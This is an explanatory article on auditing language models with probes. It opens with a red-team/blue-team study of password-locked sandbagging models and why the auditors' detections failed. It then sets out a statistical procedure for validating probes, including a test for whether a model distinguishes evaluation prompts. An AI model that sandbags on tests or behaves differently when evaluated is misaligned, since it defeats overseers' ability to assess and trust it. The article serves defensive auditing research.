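In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute tested how well auditors could detect sandbagging, which means performing below one's ability on a test (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A red team prepared five models, and a blue team that did not know how they had been trained had to work out which were sandbagging. The two sandbaggers scored at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test when given a password. The three benign models scored no more than five points below the models they came from on any included test.

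In phase one, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but not train the models. Phase two added 80 person-hours and allowed training. The table gives the blue team's overall probability that each model was sandbagging. The team's verdict was correct if this probability was at least 90% for a sandbagger or at most 50% for a benign model.

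| Model | Actual behaviour | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

Only one of the five verdicts in phase one was correct. The blue team flagged all three benign models and wrote that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment. The scoring rules probably encouraged the team to exaggerate its probabilities, but its ranking was also wrong.

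These errors were visible because the audit included benign models; an auditor who flagged every model would have caught both sandbaggers. Yew is the clearest case because it was functionally identical to the small reference model that the blue team knew to be benign. It only appeared to be larger, so the team expected more of it and found its ordinary mistakes suspicious. However, three benign models are too few to estimate the false-positive rate. Even if the blue team had cleared all three, its true rate could have been as high as 63%, since a team with that rate would clear all three 5% of the time.

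Most of the false alarms came from transcripts and prompting. The linear deception probes did better. The blue team trained them on true and false statements that followed an instruction to play an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's deception scores were high across many tests, at both a middle layer and the last one, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. After the game, Taylor and colleagues confirmed that these scores were higher when Cedar was sandbagging than when it had the password, even after controlling for whether its answers were right. The exception was noughts and crosses, where the probes tended to indicate more deception when Cedar played correctly.

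The blue team saw the signal on Cedar but did not trust it enough to act on it. That caution was reasonable, because von Klinski and colleagues report that a probe trained on nearly the same data, using instructions to be honest or dishonest, fell below chance when true and false answers shared a prompt.

As the red team had expected, the probes also misfired on harmless but unusual habits of expression that it had given Baobab and Oak. The blue team could see that these habits were causing the high scores but could not remove their effect to check for an underlying signal of deception. A random-label control would not have revealed the problem, because the habits were real features of the text and not something the probes had memorised.

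Maple's false alarm came from calibration. The blue team judged whether a model's test scores were high by comparing them with its scores on a small set of harmless conversations. Maple's test scores looked high, but the difference disappeared when Taylor and colleagues later used a larger and more varied set. They describe a trade-off in choosing these conversations. The auditor needs examples on which the model is certainly not sandbagging, but also wants them to resemble the tests, where it might be. A model with suspicious activations even on the harmless conversations would have a higher baseline, so its test scores would look normal.

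Validation worked better for Oak. The blue team told each model to sandbag and checked whether the probe's score rose as the model's performance fell. On Oak the score did not rise, so the team discarded that probe, and the later analysis confirmed that it could not detect Oak's sandbagging. The same check on Cedar left the team unsure what Cedar's probe was measuring. Taylor and colleagues think that examining more closely which tokens triggered the probes could have increased confidence in some of them, but that indisputable evidence would have been hard to get.

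## A procedure for widening probes in an audit

The blue team in the sandbagging audit had a probe signal pointing to the right model, but no test strong enough to justify acting on it. Each test covered so far rules out only some of the alternative explanations for a probe's score. "Lack of use" in the table means that the model may never use what the probe reads.

| Test | Result | Can exclude | Leaves open |
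|---|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled among examples | Probes for prompt-extraction attempts fell to an AUROC of 0.50–0.52 | Chance | Memorisation, confounds, computation by the probe, lack of use |
| Fixed random tag for each word | On ELMo, an MLP got 97.3% of real tags right and 92.8% of random ones | Memorisation, if selectivity is high | Confounds, computation by the probe, lack of use |
| Codelength | ELMo's random tags still compressed 17-fold | Chance; also memorisation, if a control has a much longer code | Confounds, computation by the probe, lack of use |
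| Accuracy at several levels of complexity | BERT's lead over word vectors was 0.04 on English tags and 0.17 on parsing | Memorisation, in part | Confounds, computation by the probe, lack of use |
| Random answers, with test inputs held out | On object colours in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, control probes scored 0.88–0.99 and real ones 0.82–0.88 | Label frequencies | Confounds, computation by the probe, lack of use |
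| Same probe on an earlier layer | An MLP read volatility from PatchTST's embedding with 99.0% accuracy | Computation by the probe, if the score rises between layers | Confounds, lack of use |
| New meanings for the instructions | A two-layer MLP lost only 1.7 to 6.2 points on the robot programs | Computation by the probe, if the drop is large | Confounds, lack of use |
| Untrained copy of the network | A flexible map reached 100% on untrained Pythia models | Computation by the probe or map, in part | Confounds, lack of use |
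| Decoder given only the text | Text alone and activations from Llama both gave 0.64 | Answers available from the text | Confounds, lack of use |
| Data that separate the target from a confound | In Jayabahu's game, the AUROC for truth was 0.006 without such data and 1.000 with them | That confound | Other confounds, lack of use |
| Intervention | Edits to a 64-unit GRU worked 87% of the time, though an MLP probe decoded 4% of sequences | Lack of use | A map that produces the answers itself |
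| Benign models | The sandbagging audit flagged all three | Harmless habits that trigger the probe | Missed encodings |

The hardest explanation to rule out is that the probe does the computation itself. Every test for this compares two scores, and the comparison is informative only if the baseline lacks what the model has added.

### The steps

Barez and colleagues list six standards for probing studies: report control tasks, prefer the least expressive probe, test causal relevance, examine trends across layers, distinguish what a model encodes from what it uses, and check that findings are stable across seeds and data splits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds explicit null models, which are systems known to lack the mechanism being studied. Below, "established" marks steps that researchers already take or recommend, and "proposed" marks steps synthesized from the experiments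 above.

1. Write down the property, the labelling rule, the layers, the token positions, the probe families and settings, and the score that will count as a detection. (Established.)
2. Divide the data into training, selection and confirmation sets. Keep examples that share a question, person or template in the same set, and take some confirmation data from a new source. (Established.)
3. Train linear probes, then quadratic ones, then small MLPs on the same examples. Vary the layer and token position before adding hidden units. (Proposed.)
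4. Give each probe a control task built around the shortcut it might take, and measure codelength on both tasks. (Each is established; using both is proposed.)
5. Score three baselines: the most common label, a classifier that sees only the text, and the same probe families on an earlier layer and on untrained copies of the model. (Established.)
6. Plant a property of known strength in the activations and check that the search finds it. (Proposed.)
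7. Correct the best score for the size of the search. (Established in brain imaging.)
8. Freeze the chosen probe, then test it once on the confirmation set and on models known to lack the property. (The frozen probe and new data are established; requiring benign models is proposed.)
9. Change the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. (Established.)

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* is a good example of step 2. It trained probes on seven of eight scenario types and tested them on the remaining one. It used separate probes for Chinese and English examples, so a story and its translation could not be split between the training and test sets.

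In step 3, the auditor needs to know whether a wider probe's gain is larger than chance would explain. Both probes label the same examples, so only those on which they disagree matter. Suppose that, out of 200 confirmation examples, only the MLP is right on 18 and only the linear probe is right on 6. If the probes were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the MLP would occur about 1.1% of the time. To attribute the gain to the model, the auditor must still show that the MLP does better on this layer than on the baselines.

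The planted property in step 6 should be one that a linear probe cannot read. For each example, toss two coins to get a and y, each +1 or −1, and add

s(a·u + a·y·v)

to the activations, where u and v are two perpendicular directions and s is the strength. The projection on u contains a and the projection on v contains a·y, so their product reveals y, while neither does so alone. By raising s until the search finds y in most trials, the auditor learns roughly how strong such an encoding has to be before the search detects it.

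Step 8 uses a frozen probe because retraining can itself change the result, as Jayabahu found. The auditor also has to set a threshold. Moustafa and colleagues note that deployed lie detectors need strict limits on false positives, which an AUROC does not provide. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of benign models would trigger an alarm, an auditor would need to test 59 independent benign models with no alarms. Few audits will have that many, so the report should give the number tested.

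For step 9, the social attribution study compared each edit with two control edits of the same size at the same layer and token. One used a random direction, and the other used a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels. These controls test whether the effect depends on the direction the probe learned. If the edit needs a nonlinear map, the auditor should learn the map without using the model's answers.

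### Testing against randomised networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested.

The paper treats a random-network baseline as a formal test. The researcher runs the same analysis on B randomised networks and computes

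p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

The smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), or about 0.048 for 20 networks. Adding one to both the numerator and the denominator keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level, however few networks the researcher uses.

In one experiment, linear probes classified film reviews as positive or negative from each layer of BERT. All layers did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from 100 randomly initialised copies. For part-of-speech tags, only the middle layers beat the random copies. As in ELMo, much of the information about tags comes from the word embeddings and survives random layers. In a third experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160M. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and randomised layers reduced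 this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the randomised ones.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests a null model that applies a random rotation to the activations. This doesn't help if the auditor applies the rotation at the layer the probe reads, because rotating a linear probe's weights to match gives exactly the same score.

### The best of 640 fits

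Suppose an auditor tries 32 layers, four probe families (linear, quadratic, and MLPs with one or two hidden layers) and five settings for each. That makes 640 fits. The auditor scores them all on 200 examples, half of them labelled yes. If the activations contain nothing about the property, each fit has an expected accuracy of 0.5 and a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035

The highest of 640 independent scores lies on average about 3.1 standard errors above the mean, at about 0.61.

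*Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images*, a study of brain recordings, gives the thresholds for a single test of this size. Accuracy must exceed 56% for significance at the 0.05 level, 58% at 0.01 and 61% at 0.001. An auditor who did not account for the search could therefore mistake the best of 640 useless probes for roughly a one-in-a-thousand result. About 25 of the 640 would pass the 56% threshold.

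A Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 by the number of fits, which here raises the threshold to about 64%. This is stricter than necessary, because neighbouring layers and similar probes tend to make the same mistakes. Repeating the whole search on shuffled labels takes these similarities into account:

1. Shuffle the labels once, and use the same shuffled labels for all 640 fits.
2. Retrain every probe and keep only the best held-out score.
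3. Repeat this B times to get B best scores.
4. Compute p with the formula above, counting the shuffled searches whose best score is at least as high as the real one.

With 99 shuffles, the result is significant at the 0.05 level if at most four shuffled searches match or beat the real one. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a brain-imaging paper, explains that the maximum is the right quantity to record because a set of tests contains at least one false positive exactly when its highest score passes the threshold.

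*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) applies this method to measures of how similar two networks' representations are. Researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the highest similarity. For unrelated synthetic networks, that maximum rose with the number of layers. Correcting each pair separately did not fix this, but correcting the maximum did. After corrections for both the number of layers and the width of the representations, an earlier finding that larger language and vision models have increasingly similar overall geometry largely disappeared, although the models still tended to agree on which inputs are close neighbours.

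The main drawback is the amount of computation, since 99 shuffles require 63,360 extra fits. *Excess Separability* (2026), which presents a method for checking whether a model has seen a benchmark in training, describes a shortcut for probes fitted by least squares. These probes' predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels, so each shuffle needs only one multiplication. The shortcut doesn't work for logistic probes or MLPs.

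An auditor with enough data can avoid most of this increase in the threshold by choosing one probe on the selection set and testing only that probe on 200 untouched examples. The 56% threshold then applies. The auditor can instead measure codelength. If the labels are independent fair coin tosses, the chance that at least one of 640 codes saves k bits or more is at most 640 × 2^(−k), which falls below 5% at k = 14.

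These corrections rule out only chance as an explanation. The MLP that computed variance from PatchTST's embedding would easily have passed them. To test other explanations, the auditor should repeat the search on the control task and the untrained networks, and keep the best score from each.

### Finding the first layer

Auditors may also want to report where in the network a property first appears. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues, 2026) measures how often chance alone produces such a finding. The researchers trained linear probes on the 48 blocks of Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules bound to them. The probes predicted which parts of a protein form a binding pocket. The researchers used the same 100 sets of shuffled labels to set a 5% threshold for each block.

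With shuffled labels, at least one block passed its threshold in about 70% of runs. If the 48 blocks had been independent, this would have happened in 91% of runs, so they behaved like about 23 independent tests. Requiring three consecutive blocks to pass reduced the rate to between 12% and 17%, and requiring five reduced it to between 4% and 7%.

The five-block rule was chosen in advance, using synthetic data in which the start of the signal was known. In one case with a weak signal starting at stage 20, the three-block rule placed the start at stage 1. The right number of blocks depends on how strongly neighbouring layers resemble each other, so an auditor should calibrate it for each model.

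Testing from the top down is another way to locate a property without getting a false positive at every level. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) describes a method that tests a large group of units first and tests its subgroups only if that group passes.

### When shuffling individual labels is invalid

A permutation test assumes that, if the property were unrelated to the activations, the shuffled data would be as likely as the original data. *Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) explains that this assumption fails when examples depend on one another, as repeated measurements of one person do. The researcher then has to use only shuffles that preserve the dependence.

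Suppose the 200 test prompts are 25 questions in eight phrasings each. If every probe gives the same answer to all phrasings of a question, the test has only 25 independent results. The standard error is then 0.10, and the best of 640 useless probes will typically score about 0.80. Shuffling labels among individual prompts would produce best scores near 0.61, so almost any search over useless probes would look significant. The auditor should shuffle labels between whole questions, moving each question's eight labels as a group. This works only for questions with the same number of phrasings and the same dependence among them.

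If labels vary within a group, the auditor can shuffle them within that group. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues shuffled labels only within each protein, so every protein kept its share of positive labels. They argue that shuffling across proteins would lower the threshold for reasons unrelated to the probe.

Some datasets have too few groups for any valid test. When all the test prompts come from one benchmark and all the ordinary prompts from one collection of conversations, there are only two groups, and the only rearrangement swaps their labels, which leaves the accuracy unchanged. Adding more prompts from the same two sources doesn't help. With four sources of each kind, there are 70 arrangements in 35 mirror-image pairs, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.03.

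### Fifty properties, two of them present

Even a well-calibrated search produces many false detections when few of the properties tested are present. Suppose an auditor looks for 50 properties, of which the model represents two. The search has 80% power, meaning that it detects a property that is present 80% of the time, and it falsely detects 5% of absent ones. On average, it yields

true detections = 2 × 0.80 = 1.6

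false detections = 48 × 0.05 = 2.4

Only 40% of the detections are true. The 5% false-positive rate must also apply to the whole search for each property. If the auditor counts a property as present when any of 640 independent fits passes 56%, practically all 48 absent properties will appear present.

The Bonferroni correction tests each property at 0.05/50, or 0.001, which reduces the expected number of false detections to 0.05. For a typical test with roughly normal scores, it also reduces the power from 80% to 27%, and restoring it takes about 2.5 times as much data. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which *Excess Separability* recommends for audits of several benchmarks or models, limits the expected share of detections that are false. It compares the smallest of the 50 p-values with 0.001, the second smallest with 0.002, and so on. When only two of the properties are present, it is almost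 as strict as Bonferroni.

Retesting only the detections on new data often takes fewer resources. With the same power and false-detection rate, an average of 1.28 true and 0.12 false detections would pass the retest, so 91% would be true. However, retesting removes only errors due to chance. A confound will probably cause the same detection again unless the new data come from a source without it.

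The correction has to cover everything the auditor tested, including properties the final report leaves out. *Mega-analysis methods in ENIGMA*, from a brain-imaging consortium, recommends counting every type of measurement and every hypothesis as well as every brain region.

### Wording the findings

A positive finding should name the probe family, the data and the baselines, and should claim no more than they support. For example, with invented figures:

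> A quadratic probe at layer 14 separates test prompts from ordinary ones in data from two new sources (AUROC 0.88, 95% interval 0.84 to 0.92). A linear probe reaches 0.61, a text classifier 0.70, and quadratic probes on untrained copies of the model at most 0.66. The result remains significant after correcting for 640 fits (p = 0.01). The audit did not test whether the model uses the distinction.

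This supports the claim that training made the distinction easier for a quadratic probe to read, but not the claim that the model knows when it is being tested. If the auditor has also intervened on the model, the finding can include a causal claim. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, recommends that researchers name their method, list the assumptions behind the claim, test at least one of them and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. For instance, an auditor who edits a direction assumes that the edit leaves other properties unchanged.

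A negative finding should describe the search and its sensitivity:

> Linear, quadratic and small MLP probes at 32 layers did not detect the distinction. The same search found a planted quadratic property in 18 of 20 trials. It could have missed a weaker signal, a different kind of encoding, or information at token positions that the audit did not examine.

Auditors should not report that the property is absent, because a p-value above 0.05 means only that chance could plausibly have produced the score. The planted property shows how well the search detects one kind of encoding, but the search may miss others. For example, the GRUs stored their sequences in a form that both linear and MLP probes almost completely missed. Barez and colleagues consider it inappropriate to conclude from low probe accuracy that a property is not encoded.

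A finding is undecided when the evidence leaves a specific alternative open, and the wording should name it:

> An MLP probe reaches an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.61 for a linear probe. The MLP also reaches 0.82 on the input embeddings, so it may be computing the property itself.

"Undecided" is also the right word when the interval is wide. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues ran a planned comparison of probe scores for two groups of proteins: those whose family and binding pocket both resembled the model's training data, and those for which neither did. The difference was 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.096 to 0.169. They write that the comparison "returned nothing", but "undecided" would be more accurate, because the interval includes both zero and a difference three times as large as the estimate.
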